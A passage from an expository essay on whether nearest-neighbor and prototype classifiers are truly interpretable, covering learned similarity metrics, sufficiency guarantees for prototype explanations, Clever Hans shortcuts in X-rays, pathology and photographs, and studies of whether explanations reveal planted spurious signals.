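*Linear models also have learned weights.* A linear model multiplies each feature by a learned weight and adds up the results, and people call it interpretable. One could reply to the critics that a learned metric should not be held to a stricter standard. Lipton gives part of the answer by denying that linear models are always interpretable. They lose simulatability when they have too many features and decomposability when the features are heavily engineered. The weights in a credit score are readable because they belong to things like late payments and debt ratio. The (1, 3) metric in the lesion example is also readable, since anyone can see that the tag counts three times as much as the lesion score. The reply therefore works for metrics over a few named features but fails for deep embeddings, whose numbers have no names. A linear classifier that takes an embedding as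 its input is unreadable for the same reason. The critics can accept learned weights, because their argument is about the features.

Critics can agree that a partly faithful explanation is still worth having, since a neighbor list helps someone who wants to dispute a stored case. It helps less when someone is checking whether the model relies on a shortcut, because they need to know which features of the query caused those cases to be retrieved. Jacovi and Goldberg warn that "inherently interpretable" is a claim researchers should test as strictly as they test post-hoc explanations. Their example is attention weights, which set how much each word counts in some networks. Researchers treated these weights as self-explanatory until later work cast doubt on that.

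In a forward simulation test, people predict the model's output from the input and the explanation. A neighbor list passes trivially, because people can work out the output from the labels on it. A harder version would have people predict which stored cases the model will retrieve for a new query, which would test their understanding of the similarity metric.

Jacovi and Goldberg want faithfulness to be graded, and suggest doing so by model and task or by region of the input space. A single grade suits a neighbor list badly, because the list shows the vote count exactly but doesn't explain why those neighbors ranked nearest. Averaging the two would hide the missing explanation, which is what a user most needs to know about.

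Grading by region works better. For a new query with a lesion score of 0.9 and the full tag, the three nearest cases are A, B and C under both scalings. The choice of scaling therefore makes no difference, and the list of neighbors accounts for nearly everything that could have changed the label. That choice did decide the label for the original query, which had a score of 0.1. Researchers could in principle rerun a vote under several reasonable embeddings and flag the queries whose labels change.

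A doctor who says that a mole looks like a melanoma usually can't explain how she sees the resemblance, and Lipton remarks that people have none of his three kinds of transparency. But other doctors can look at the same two moles and say whether they agree, because they have much the same eyesight and training. It may be fair to ask more of a program, because we have to measure whether an embedding agrees with people in this way.

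### How many cases guarantee the answer

The five steps assume that the list fully explains the last function. This is true of a plain vote if the reader sees all $k$ neighbors. But in a prototype network, every prototype contributes to the score of every class, and the usual display shows only the few highest scores. How many scores would be enough to guarantee the prediction?

In *Formal Abductive Latent Explanations for Prototype-Based Networks*, Soria, Chihani and colleagues (2025) define an abductive latent explanation as a set of facts about the query's similarity to the prototypes such that any input for which the same facts hold must get the same label. "Latent" means that the facts concern embeddings rather than pixels. An abductive latent explanation corresponds to a sufficient reason, with similarity scores in place of features.

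Their example is a classifier of penguins with five prototypes. The names are for the reader's convenience, since the network has no such labels.

| Prototype | Score for the query | Weight for emperor | Weight for royal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emperor beak | 1 | 10 | 0 |
| Emperor's yellow neck patch | 3 | 10 | 0 |
| Black back, white belly | 1 | 7 | 5 |
| Royal beak | 8 | 0 | 10 |
| Royal's yellow crest | 2 | 0 | 15 |

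The total is 47 for emperor and 115 for royal, so the network predicts "royal penguin". The one-prototype explanation is "because of the royal beak, which scored 8". But another image could also score 8 on the royal beak, with 6 on the emperor beak, 7 on the neck patch and the other scores unchanged. Its totals would be 137 for emperor and 115 for royal, so the same explanation would go with the label "emperor penguin".

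The simplest procedure adds prototypes in order of their scores and checks the worst case after each one. Because the list is in order, every unlisted prototype must score between 0 and the lowest score shown. With only the royal beak on the list, the others could score up to 8. The worst case for "royal" gives the first three prototypes 8 and the crest 0, and emperor wins by 216 to 120. Adding the neck patch, which scores 3, means the rest can score at most 3. The worst case is now 30 + 30 + 21 = 81 for emperor and 80 + 15 = 95 for royal, so royal wins whatever the remaining scores are. These two scores are enough to explain the prediction, although the neck patch is evidence for emperor.

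Two further procedures use pairs of an image region and a prototype. If region $z_l$ is a known distance from prototype $p_j$, its distance from any other prototype $p_i$ lies within limits:

$$|d(z_l, p_j) - d(p_j, p_i)| \le d(z_l, p_i) \le d(z_l, p_j) + d(p_j, p_i)$$

The program adds pairs until these limits guarantee the label, then removes any pair not needed for the guarantee. The other procedure treats each known distance as the radius of a sphere around a prototype and encloses the intersection of these spheres in a smaller sphere.

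Soria and colleagues trained a ProtoPNet on each of seven image collections. On average, the ten highest-scoring prototypes were enough for the guarantee only on handwritten digits. For the 200 species of birds, the guarantee took an average of 239 prototypes, added in order of score. In pairs of one prototype and one image region, it took about 670 for photographs that the network classified correctly and 98,000 for those it misclassified, which is all 2,000 prototypes paired with all 49 regions. The average across all photographs was more than 10,000 pairs. Soria and colleagues concede that people arguably can't interpret sets this large, and they regard this as a finding about prototype networks that "nuances their previous claim of interpretability."

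The sizes are calculated for the worst case. Each omitted prototype could add a little to some rival species, and with 2,000 prototypes those small amounts add up. But this worst case may be impossible for any real image, because the program sets a separate limit for each prototype and then assumes that all the limits are reached together. The sizes therefore probably overstate how many prototypes a reader would need.

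*Beyond L2* (Soria, Grastien and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up that covers other kinds of prototype network, supports this suspicion. For the same network trained on flowers, the limits from pairwise distances gave an average of 10,438 pairs, while the limits from intersecting regions gave 187, so most of the larger number was due to the method of proof.

The follow-up also shows that the design of the network matters. In PIP-Net, the scores of all the prototypes for one region add up to 1 and most of the weights are zero, so few omitted prototypes can affect the result. On average, 18 prototypes were enough to guarantee the label of a bird. This offers some encouragement to advocates of interpretable models, since PIP-Net's explanations were short and nearly complete, and its accuracy on birds was 82.7%, compared with 83.9% for ProtoPNet.

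The same reasoning works for a weighted vote. Suppose 20 neighbors have weights $\exp(\cos/0.07)$. If the nearest has a cosine similarity 0.21 higher than the second, each of the other 19 has at most 5% of its weight. Together they have at most 95%, so the nearest neighbor alone determines the label. If its lead is only 0.07, the other 19 could together have seven times its weight, so showing it alone would not prove the label. A program could easily calculate how many neighbors to display for each query, instead of always showing the same number.

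Even a complete set of this kind proves only that the label follows from the similarity scores. It doesn't explain why the royal beak scored 8.

### Where the two views part

Both sides agree on how a retrieval classifier works. They disagree, or would have to disagree, on these questions:

- Does explaining a decision include explaining how the program chose the neighbors? Advocates of the first view think it is enough to show the cases that produced the label. The critics think the choice of cases is most of the decision.
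- When an embedding places two inputs close together, do people also find them similar, and for the same reasons?
- If the neighbors share an irrelevant feature, will someone who looks at them notice? Rudin expects so, at least for something as visible as a word printed on an X-ray.
- Can someone change which neighbors appear without changing the label, or make a biased classifier produce an innocent-looking list?
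- Do readers take a list of neighbors as a record of the vote, or as evidence of what the program found relevant?
- Can researchers explain the similarity scores themselves, or build the scores from features with names, without losing much accuracy? If they can, the critics' third step no longer holds, and the two views would largely agree about such a classifier.

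## When the neighbors share an irrelevant feature

Rudin expects people to notice when an interpretable model depends on something irrelevant. With a retrieval classifier, they would have to notice it by looking at the neighbors. But neighbors usually share several features with the query, and the list doesn't show which of those features made them rank highest.

### One list, several possible reasons

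Any metric that ranks the same $k$ cases first produces the same list of neighbors, whatever features it uses. In the lesion example, the query with a lesion score of 0.9 had the same three neighbors under both scalings. One dermatologist might conclude from the list that the program compares lesions, and another that it compares equipment marks. The list is consistent with both conclusions, so neither dermatologist can tell from it alone which features the program used.

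Seeing more neighbors doesn't necessarily help the reader tell which feature the metric uses. To separate two features, the reader needs cases that have one and lack the other, and a metric that ranks by one of them tends to leave those cases out. Shortcuts are especially hard to detect because they correlate with the label in the training data, so a metric based on a shortcut will mostly retrieve cases with the right label, just as a good metric would.

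The following example is invented, but it shows how little the labels can reveal. Suppose doctors often lay a small ruler beside a lesion that worries them, and 95% of the stored photographs with a ruler show the disease. Suppose also that the network ranks photographs by the ruler alone. A query with a ruler then gets five neighbors with rulers, and if their diagnoses are independent, the probability that all five show the disease is

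$$0.95^5 \approx 0.77$$

In another 20% of cases, four of the five neighbors show the disease. Overall, the majority vote is "disease" 99.9% of the time, and the classifier is right on about 95% of the queries with a ruler. If several of the photographs come from one patient, their diagnoses are not independent, and unanimous lists are even more common.

A metric that ranks by the lesion might instead retrieve neighbors with the query's own diagnosis 95% of the time. For a diseased query, it returns five diseased neighbors in 77% of cases, as the ruler metric does, so a unanimous list doesn't show which metric produced it. For a healthy lesion photographed with a ruler, the lesion metric would almost never return five diseased neighbors, while the ruler metric still does so 77% of the time. Only one in 20 queries with a ruler shows a healthy lesion, and a reader who doesn't already know the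 diagnosis can't tell which ones do.

The reader can also look at the photographs and see five rulers. How suspicious that is depends on how common rulers are among diseased cases. If 80% of the diseased photographs have one, five diseased neighbors chosen by their lesions would all have rulers $0.8^5 \approx 33\%$ of the time, so seeing five rulers only triples the odds that the metric is matching rulers rather than lesions. If the share is 30%, the figure is $0.3^5 \approx 0.24\%$, and five rulers are strong evidence that the metric is matching rulers. The more reliably a shortcut accompanies the disease, the harder it is to spot this way. The reader also has to think of counting rulers.

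### X-rays that matched by their annotations

The horse Clever Hans seemed to do arithmetic but was reacting to his questioners' posture. Researchers now use his name for models that reach correct answers for the wrong reasons. In *The Clever Hans Effect in Unsupervised Learning* (2024), Kauffmann, Dippel and colleagues looked for the effect in networks trained without task labels, which supply many of the embeddings that retrieval classifiers use. *Nature Machine Intelligence* published a later version in 2025 as *Explainable AI reveals Clever Hans effects in unsupervised learning models*.

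Their first experiment imitated the early months of the pandemic, when few X-rays of COVID patients were available. They combined 2,597 older chest X-rays from the National Institutes of Health (NIH), none of which showed COVID, with 535 images from a public GitHub collection, 342 of which showed COVID. They then trained a linear classifier on embeddings from PubMedCLIP, a version of the image network CLIP trained further on radiology images and their captions.

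This classifier does not hold a neighbor vote, but it is closely related to one. Kauffmann and colleagues show that its score for a query $x$ can take the form

$$s(x) = \sum_i \alpha_i \, f(x) \cdot f(x_i) + \theta$$

where $f$ is the network, $x_i$ is a training image, and training sets the weights $\alpha_i$ and the constant $\theta$. A positive score means COVID. Each training image thus has a say that depends on its dot product with the query, and if the dot products reflect something irrelevant, so does the score.

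On 140 test images, the classifier had a balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy on the two classes) of 88.6%. It correctly classified all 45 COVID-free images from the NIH but labeled 10 of the 25 COVID-free images from GitHub (40%) as COVID. With only 25 images, the true error rate for the GitHub images could plausibly be anywhere from about 23% to 59%, but the difference between the two sources is too large to be chance.

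To find the reason, Kauffmann and colleagues used BiLRP, which divides a similarity score among pairs of regions, one from each image. For the pairs of COVID images they show, the score came mostly from text-like annotations on both X-rays. Images from the NIH made up 94% of the COVID-free training images and typically had their annotations in the upper right corner. The COVID-free images from GitHub had different annotations, so they did not match most of their own class.

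A retrieval classifier with this metric could have shown a doctor a COVID patient's X-ray beside other COVID patients' X-rays, and nothing in the diagnoses would have looked wrong. The doctor might have noticed the annotations, but X-rays often have them. The evidence that annotations caused the ten errors is indirect, because Kauffmann and colleagues did not erase the text and reclassify the images, and the two sources probably also differed in equipment and patients.

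### Trucks with logos, fish with people

They did change the suspected feature in the experiments with ordinary photographs. They trained linear classifiers on four networks' embeddings of ImageNet photographs, which showed 8 kinds of truck and 16 kinds of fish. CLIP had learned to match images with captions. SimCLR and Barlow Twins had learned to match two altered crops of the same photograph, and the fourth network had learned from ordinary labels.

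BiLRP showed that CLIP scored two pictures of garbage trucks as similar largely because of a text logo in the lower left corner. To test this, Kauffmann and colleagues inserted a similar logo into all 400 test images of trucks. In the fish photographs, people often hold up the catch. All three networks trained without labels responded to the person and hardly at all to the fish. CLIP responded mainly to the face, and the other two to the body. The table gives each classifier's accuracy in percent. For the column with people, Kauffmann and colleagues reweighted the species so that the presence of a person no longer helped to predict the species.

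| Network | Trucks | Trucks, logo added | Fish | Fish with people | Fish without people |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 85.0 | 80.5 | 86.5 | 83.8 | 82.5 |
| SimCLR | 74.8 | 74.5 | 82.2 | 78.6 | 78.4 |
| Barlow Twins | 80.2 | 80.2 | 83.1 | 75.6 | 81.1 |
| Trained on labels | 83.8 | 83.2 | 86.2 | 84.2 | 81.9 |

The logo lowered CLIP's accuracy by 4.5 points, or 18 images, and the other networks' by at most 0.6 points. Of CLIP's 78 errors on the images with logos, 43 were other kinds of truck that it classified as garbage trucks. When Kauffmann and colleagues removed five internal channels that responded strongly to text, accuracy with the logos rose to 85.0%, and accuracy without them barely changed, from 85.0% to 85.2%. This is good evidence that the text caused the extra errors. When they removed 20 channels, accuracy was only 81.2% on both sets.

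The evidence from the fish is weaker. Barlow Twins was 5.5 points less accurate on photographs with people than on those without, which suggests that the people caused some of its errors. But SimCLR did about equally badly on both, so people don't explain its lower accuracy on photographs that include them. The errors are more telling, because in both networks more than 70% of them put a fish in one of the six species that most often appear with people, compared with 55.4% for the network trained on labels.

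Kauffmann and colleagues attribute such features, which the networks learned without labels, more to the training method than to the images. If the task is to match two crops of one photograph, a person in the middle appears in both crops and is enough to match them, so training does little to make the network represent the fish. If the task is to match a photograph with its caption, printed text and faces are useful clues. Collecting more photographs of the same kind would probably not fix either problem.

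### A distance nobody trained

The same problem can arise without a learned metric. Kauffmann and colleagues also built D2Neighbors, a program that inspects products by comparing their images pixel by pixel. It scores a new image $x$ by its distance to the images $u_1, \dots, u_N$ of products without defects:

$$o(x) = -\frac{1}{\gamma} \log \frac{1}{N} \sum_j \exp\bigl(-\gamma \lVert x - u_j \rVert^2\bigr)$$

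This formula acts as a soft minimum, so the nearest images count most, and the constant $\gamma$ controls how much more they count. A high score means that nothing in the collection resembles the product, so the program reports a defect.

They tested it on bottles, capsules, pills, toothbrushes and pieces of wood, chosen because the program did well on them. Its average F1 score, which combines the share of defects found with the share of alarms that are correct, was 0.92 out of 1. They then switched to a better method of shrinking the photographs, which smooths the edges between pixels. F1 fell to 0.80, and the share of defects the program missed rose from 4% to 26%.

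Smoothing improved the images but made the program worse. Part of every distance had come from fine grain, such as the hairs of a toothbrush or the texture of wood. Removing this grain lowered all the scores, so many defective products no longer scored high enough to raise an alarm. Adjusting the alarm level might have recovered some of the loss.

An example with invented numbers shows how grain can matter so much. A 224 × 224 color image has about 150,000 values. If a defect changes 500 of them by 0.5, it adds 500 × 0.25 = 125 to the squared distance. If grain changes all 150,000 by only 0.03, it adds 150,000 × 0.0009 = 135, which is more than the defect adds. With absolute differences instead of squares, the grain would outweigh the defect by 4,500 to 250, and with fourth powers it would hardly count. The results followed the same order, with F1 falling from 0.93 to 0.74 for absolute differences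 and from 0.91 to 0.83 for fourth powers.

Anyone can read the formula for squared distance, but a worker who saw a toothbrush beside its nearest match would not have guessed that the grain affected the match. An unlearned metric is easier to repair, though. Blurring every image before the comparison brought F1 after the switch back to 0.93. The same blur helped PatchCore, a detector that compares patches by their embeddings in a trained network. Its F1 had dropped from 0.92 to 0.85 after the switch, and the blur raised it to 0.96.

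### Hospitals and scanners in tissue images

A reader can see a logo or an annotation, but other irrelevant features are harder to spot. In pathology, the study of diseased tissue, laboratories cut, stain and scan samples in slightly different ways, and these differences affect the whole image. A pathologist may notice that one slide is pinker than another, but is unlikely to see that five images are neighbors because of one scanner's optics or compression.

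de Jong and colleagues, who traced Phikon-v2's wrong neighbors to the query's own medical center, worked with 2,000 patches of tissue from five cancer types and five centers. For the 50 nearest neighbors of every patch, they divided the number that shared its cancer type by the number that shared its center. The ratio was 0.74 for Phikon-v2 and above 1 for only one network, Virchow2, at 1.2. From Phikon-v2's embeddings, a linear classifier identified the center of 99.3% of the patches and the cancer type of 83.0%.

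A neighbor with the query's cancer type and center counts on both sides of this ratio, although it can't show which of the two made it a neighbor. Kömen, de Jong and colleagues (2026), in *Towards robust foundation models for digital pathology*, use a stricter index in PathoROB, their benchmark for tissue networks. *A Distributional Robustness Margin For Pathology Foundation Models* (2026) gives the definition as

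$$RI = \frac{SO}{SO + OS}$$

where $SO$ is the number of neighbors with the query's class from another center and $OS$ is the number with another class from the query's center, both added up over all queries. All other neighbors drop out. Suppose a query has 50 neighbors, of which 30 share its class and center, 8 share only the class, 10 share only the center, and 2 share neither. The vote is right by a wide margin, with 38 of the 50 neighbors in the query's class. The older ratio is 38/40 = 0.95, which looks nearly balanced. The index is 8/18 ≈ 0.44, so wherever class and center disagree, the center prevails more often.

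This gets around underdetermination by counting only the neighbors for which the two explanations differ. But someone has to suspect the center beforehand, and a doctor with a handful of neighbors from a single query would usually have too few of these for the count to be useful.

Kömen and colleagues tested 20 networks on tissue from 34 medical centers and found weaknesses in all of them. Networks with a low index also tended to fail at finding similar diagnostic cases, the task closest to a neighbor vote. According to BIFOLD, the Berlin research institute where several of the researchers work, one model confidently labeled a clearly malignant patch as normal because it came from a hospital the model had associated with healthy tissue.

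In *Contrastive fine-tuning against stain and scanner bias improves robustness and downstream performance*, retraining raised Phikon-v2's index from 0.470 to 0.836 and Virchow2's from 0.861 to 0.909. The paper also tested retrieval by searching 256 candidates for the image of the same spot of tissue under a different scanner or stain. Before retraining, the nearest candidate was correct in 75% to 98% of searches across scanners, depending on the network, and in 56% to 83% across stains. After retraining, it was correct in more than 99% of searches across scanners and 88% to 93% across stains. The test included scanners and stains left out of training, but the spots of tissue were the same as in training, so the gains on new tissue may be smaller.

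A hospital's signature in the embeddings does not always affect the diagnosis, however. *With foundation-model features, aggregator complexity does not improve cross-hospital discrimination* (2026) predicted which hospital a stomach-tissue slide came from by a vote of its 15 nearest slides. The vote was right 91.0% of the time, compared with 52% for always guessing the most common hospital. Subtracting each hospital's average embedding reduced the vote's accuracy to 70.9%. Stronger corrections reduced it to below 60% but did not improve tissue classification, so the signature that remained after the subtraction apparently did not harm that task.

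*Impact of tissue staining and scanner variation* (2026) compared seven networks on 14 types of soft-tissue tumor, also with mixed results. In the embeddings of two of them, UNI-v2 and TITAN, tumor type mattered more than stain or scanner. Even the best networks lost 6% to 10% of their accuracy on slides from several institutions that did their own staining. Adding a few slides with outside staining to the classifier's training data removed much of the loss.

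For a retrieval classifier, the equivalent is to store cases of every class from each hospital. In the lesion example with (1, 3) scaling, all the stored cases with a strong tag were malignant, so a strong tag favored that diagnosis. If we add two benign cases with the full tag, at (0.2, 1.0) and (0.3, 1.0), they are 0.1 and 0.2 from the query, and the vote changes to benign, 2 to 1, even though the metric still stretches the tag.

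## Do training examples expose a shortcut planted by the experimenter?

When Kauffmann and colleagues traced COVID predictions to annotations on X-rays, they had no independent record of what the network relied on, so they could not have known if their method had missed a second shortcut. Researchers can avoid this problem by planting a shortcut themselves. They add a mark to the training images of one class, confirm that the trained network relies on it, and check whether an explanation reveals it. This also tests Rudin's claim that people would notice such a mark with an interpretable model, or even an explained black box.

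### A tag, a stripe and a blur

Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post Hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, imagine an engineer who receives a trained network for detecting arthritis in knee X-rays and doesn't know that it relies on a hospital tag. They ask whether explanations of the network's predictions would alert her to this.

The experimenters used three tasks: sorting 12,282 X-rays of hands into five age groups, grading arthritis in 5,778 X-rays of knees, and telling ten breeds of dog apart. In each task they picked one class (pre-puberty for the hand X-rays) and altered its training images by adding a text tag ("MGH") or a pair of vertical stripes, or by blurring the background. They counted the tag and the stripes as visible signals and the blur as non-visible.

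A network can ignore a planted shortcut, and then an explanation that leaves it out is correct. Adebayo and colleagues therefore measured reliance with a spurious score. For a signal $c$ and the class $j$ that it marks, the score is

$$S(c, j) = P\bigl(\hat{y}(x + c) = j \;\big|\; \hat{y}(x) \neq j\bigr)$$

where $x$ is an image without the signal and $x + c$ is the same image with it. A score of 0.9 means that adding the tag changes 90% of the other predictions to pre-puberty. They called a model "spurious" if it scored above 0.85 for some signal, and "normal" if it scored below 0.1 for every signal and class. The words "flawed" and "sound" stand for these two groups here.

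They then compared explanations in three situations.

| Measure | Situation | Comparison | Good result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known signal | The user suspects the signal and has images that contain it | Flawed model's explanation against the correct one, which points only to the signal | Similar |
| Cause for concern | The user doesn't know the signal and has only ordinary images | Flawed model's explanation against a sound model's | Different |
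| False alarm | The images contain the signal, but a sound model ignores it | Sound model's explanation against a flawed model's | Different |

Heatmaps mark the pixels that mattered most to a prediction. Adebayo and colleagues scored the similarity between heatmaps on a scale where 1 means identical and 0.2 to 0.4 means weakly similar. When a flawed model classified a tagged image, the four heatmap methods scored between 0.47 and 0.88 against a map of the tag alone. For the blur, they scored only 0.13 to 0.35. The heatmaps also gave false positives. On tagged images, those of sound models scored 0.41 to 0.81 against the map of the tag, although these models weren't using it.

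On ordinary images, the heatmaps of flawed and sound models were only weakly similar for three of the four methods. Adebayo and colleagues still conclude that the heatmaps don't reveal an unknown tag, although by the paper's own measure the weak similarity should count in the methods' favor. Their conclusion is reasonable because the heatmaps of two sound models can also differ, and an engineer can't infer from a difference that a tag is to blame.

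Concept activation, the second type of explanation, requires the user to collect images that share a feature. It then estimates how strongly a class's score responds to that feature. It detected the tag and the stripes when the testers supplied them as concepts, but not the blur. When the testers supplied only clinical concepts, such as the wrist and the finger joints, they could not statistically distinguish flawed models from sound ones.

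### Why a better score can mean a worse model

The third type, a ranked list of training examples, looks much like a list of neighbors. But Adebayo and colleagues ranked the examples by influence functions, not by embedding similarity. An influence function estimates how much the loss (the measure of error) on a query would change if one training example counted more during training:

$$I(x, x_i) = -\nabla \ell(x)^{\top} H^{-1} \, \nabla \ell(x_i)$$

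Here $\nabla \ell$ is the gradient of the loss with respect to the model's weights, and $H$ contains the second derivatives of the training loss. These estimates can be inaccurate for deep networks. Adebayo and colleagues therefore took embeddings from all layers, compressed them to 1,000 numbers, and trained a linear model on them to imitate the network. The linear model's outputs correlated at 0.87 with the network's.

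They scored each list by the identical-class metric, the share of top-ranked training examples that belong to the query's class. This metric can favor a model that relies on a shortcut, even though it seems sensible to expect a model that has learned what a pre-puberty hand looks like to point to other pre-puberty hands. Suppose a sound model sometimes confuses adjacent age groups, so that only seven of its top ten examples for a pre-puberty hand are pre-puberty hands. It scores 70%. A model that matches tags scores 100%, because it returns ten tagged images and only pre-puberty hands have the tag. In the experiments, scores also rose for models that relied on a shortcut, and the paper warns that the metric might give "illusory confidence" in such a model.

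The lists did contain evidence of the shortcut. With flawed models, the share of top-ranked examples that carried the signal rose for all three signals, but a user would see this only by choosing a query that also carried the signal. For ordinary queries, the lists of flawed and sound models did not differ significantly.

### What 200 participants recommended

Adebayo and colleagues also asked 200 people to judge classifiers of dog breeds. About half had trained a model before, and 52 had no familiarity with machine learning. The researchers told one group about possible spurious signals but not the other. Participants saw a SmoothGrad heatmap, concept activation scores, influential training examples, or only the predictions. They rated how likely they were to recommend the model, from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely"). The table gives the median ratings.

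| Explanation | Sound model, uninformed | Sound model, informed | Flawed model, uninformed | Flawed model, informed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heatmap | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| Concept activation | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influential examples | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| None | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 |

None of the explanations led uninformed participants to reject the flawed models, since a rating of 3 is the middle of the scale. Among informed participants, only those who saw concept activation scores rejected the models, with a median rating of 2. They probably had the easiest task, because this method scores a named feature and they already knew which kinds of feature to distrust.

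Influential examples received a median of 3 in every condition. Uninformed participants who saw them rated both the flawed and the sound models significantly differently from participants who saw no explanation. The examples seem to have made people more cautious in general, but no better at telling flawed models from sound ones. An earlier study led by Adebayo, *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations* (2020), had a similar result with heatmaps. The heatmaps emphasized a planted background, but participants were unsure whether the model was reliable and did not reject it outright.

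These results count against the second half of Rudin's claim, that people would have noticed the problem in an explained black box. They are weaker evidence about an interpretable model, because the influential examples, unlike the neighbors in a vote, did not produce the prediction.

### From influence to embedding similarity

How far do the results for influential examples apply to neighbors? For a linear model on embeddings, part of the answer follows from the formula. If we leave out $H$, the influence of a training example on a query has the size

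$$\nabla \ell(x) \cdot \nabla \ell(x_i) = (r \cdot r_i)(z \cdot z_i)$$

where $z$ and $z_i$ are the embeddings, and $r$ and $r_i$ are the model's errors (the predicted probabilities minus the correct ones). The second factor is embedding similarity, measured by the dot product. The first depends on how badly the model fits each example. With two classes, a training example that the model classifies correctly with 60% confidence has an error 40 times as large as one it classifies with 99% confidence. If both are equally similar to the query, the first counts 40 times as much. Influence therefore favors examples the model finds difficult, while a neighbor vote ignores the model's errors.

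Hanawa, Yokoi and colleagues (2020) compared the two kinds of ranking directly in *Evaluation of Similarity-based Explanations*, testing 14 ways of choosing the most relevant training example on six datasets of images, texts and tables. Their identical-class test, from which Adebayo and colleagues took their metric, checks whether the chosen example has the label the model predicted. For their identical-subclass test, they merged classes at random, so that cats and frogs might share a label, and checked whether the example chosen for a cat was also a cat.

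| Ranking | Same class | Same subclass |
|---|---|---|
| Cosine similarity, last-layer embeddings | 88.8% | 63.6% |
| Euclidean distance, last-layer embeddings | 88.0% | 63.1% |
| Dot product, last-layer embeddings | 57.9% | 28.4% |
| Influence functions | 37.2% | 30.9% |
| Cosine similarity of gradients | 99.6% | 75.3% |

Influence functions did badly because a few training examples had very long gradients and ranked highest for many queries, whatever their class. The dot product has a similar weakness when some embeddings are very long, which is a reason to prefer cosine similarity in a retrieval classifier. The participants in the study by Adebayo and colleagues may therefore have been unimpressed because influence functions had chosen odd examples. But that study estimated influence differently, and its rankings agreed fairly well with those of two other methods, so the comparison isn't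 exact.

Hanawa and colleagues present both class tests as checks of plausibility. They also check faithfulness by requiring a trained network and a randomly initialized one to rank the examples differently. But they planted no shortcut, and a network that matches tags would pass most of their tests, because its ranking would differ from a random network's and its neighbors would have the right label. It might fail the subclass test. If a tag marked a merged class of five kinds of animal, a metric based only on the tag would return another cat when given a cat about one time in five. A low score could also mean that the network had merged the animals for some other reason.

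The identical-class test is even less informative for a retrieval classifier. With $k = 1$, the classifier always passes because its prediction is the nearest neighbor's label. With more neighbors, the predicted label is by definition the most common one among them. The test can fail only if it uses the true label instead of the predicted one, and even then it usually passes when the shortcut gives the right answer.

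### A trained judge in place of a person

Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022) reached a more favorable conclusion, stated in the subtitle of *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)*, that some explanations "may be effective" for detecting unknown shortcuts. For each planted signal, they trained 100 models that relied on it and 100 that did not. They then trained a separate program, the judge, on explanations from 70 models of each kind to tell from a single explanation whether a model relied on the planted signal. The score is the judge's accuracy on the remaining 60 models, and guessing gives 50%.

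| | Adebayo and colleagues | Cardozo and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Images | X-rays and photographs of dogs | Simple computer-drawn shapes |
| Signals | Tag, stripes, blurred background | Square in a corner, stripe, noise over the whole image |
| Ranking of examples | Influence functions | TracIn, which follows gradients during training |
| Judge | 200 people, and statistical comparisons | A program trained on explanations of 140 labeled models |
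| Outcome for training examples | Same median rating for sound and flawed models | 67.5% to 88.7% correct |

Heatmaps gave 72% to 83% on one set of shapes and at least 98.7% on the other. The ranking method probably doesn't explain the difference between the studies, because Adebayo and colleagues compared their own ranking with two other methods, one of which was TracIn.

The judge is the more likely reason. It was trained on 140 models labeled as flawed or not, and the flawed ones all relied on the same signal. The signal was unknown only in that nobody had described it. An engineer with one network and no collection of similarly flawed ones couldn't train such a judge, and if she had the collection, she would already know what to look for. The simple images probably helped too.

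Cardozo and colleagues acknowledge that people often cannot see the information in an explanation. The judge identified flawed models even from images that lacked the signal and belonged to other classes. An ideal list of examples, constructed to reveal nothing in such cases, gave 49.6%, as expected, but the real lists gave 70.7% to 86.0% on one of the two sets of shapes. Cardozo and colleagues suggest that a shortcut can affect how a network handles unrelated classes. Training on altered images might also have left some other trace in the flawed models, which the judge could recognize without detecting reliance on the signal.

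The two studies therefore conflict less than their titles suggest. After extensive training, a program can detect evidence of a shortcut in an explanation even if a person never sees it.

### Marking and naming the shortcut

Marking the relevant part of each training example can make the evidence visible. *Combining Feature and Instance Attribution to Detect Artifacts* (2021) did this for text by highlighting the words in influential training examples that mattered most to a prediction. In a small user study, combining influential examples with highlighted words helped practitioners most in finding a planted artifact. *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* (2025) describes a network that learned to recognize sheep by a red patch in the training images, then mistook a sheep without the patch for a cow. A heatmap of the misclassified photograph highlighted the sheep, since the photograph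 had no patch. The most influential training image showed a sheep, and a pixel map of its influence highlighted the patch.

This finding may not extend to neighbors. Influence includes training examples that pull against the prediction, so a patched sheep could appear beside a photograph labeled "cow". If a metric matches images by the patch, a sheep without one lands among other images without one, which are the cows. A reader would see a sheep surrounded by cows and know that something was wrong, but none of those neighbors would show the red patch.

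In *Uncovering Shortcut Learning in Audio Classifiers by Discovering Recurring Concepts*, Bolaños, Ferrer and Fuentes (2026) also tried to have programs describe the shortcut in words. They trained sound classifiers on clips in which a second sound always accompanied the target, such as laughter with applause. To confirm that a classifier relied on the second sound, they tested it on clips without that sound. Recall for liquid sounds fell from 0.847 to 0.579 without the woman's voice that had accompanied them in training. Recall didn't fall for the pair of dogs and a ticking clock, so this pair served as a control.

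The system extracted the moments that mattered most to each prediction, had six audio-language models describe them, and kept a description if at least three agreed. It named the shortcut in three of the four classifiers that had learned one, and didn't name the clock. In the fourth, it described the wind behind birdsong only as "continuous sound". Each classifier was a small network trained on embeddings from a network with fixed weights, so the embeddings already contained the laughter and the voices, and the small network learned to use them.

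Finding shortcuts automatically in images is harder. Delzer and Bender (2026), in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, planted strong correlations in small image datasets and tried to recover the affected groups of images with SpRAy, a program that clusters heatmaps. SpRAy worked poorly when the features were complex or when very few images broke the correlation. The validation data also had too few of these images to be reliable for choosing between models. Real medical collections are often small and one-sided too.

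*UNMASK* (Ravuru and Srivastava, 2026) studied shortcuts that were already in the data. Language models proposed patterns in the training texts, then edited each pattern out of sample texts while keeping the meaning. A classifier counted as relying on a pattern if the edits significantly lowered its probability for the associated label. On the task of deciding whether one sentence follows from another, the edits confirmed nine of ten candidate patterns for the network BERT and six for its successor RoBERTa. Neither network relied on the pattern of "always" or "every" in the first sentence with "never" or "no" in the second, although it raised the odds of the label "contradiction" tenfold in the data.

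An edit that changes only the tag in the query could also show whether a metric retrieved five tagged neighbors because of the tag. Ravuru and Srivastava concede that their edits can't hold everything else fixed, though in an audit of 100 edited texts, 94 still had the right label.

### The missing experiment

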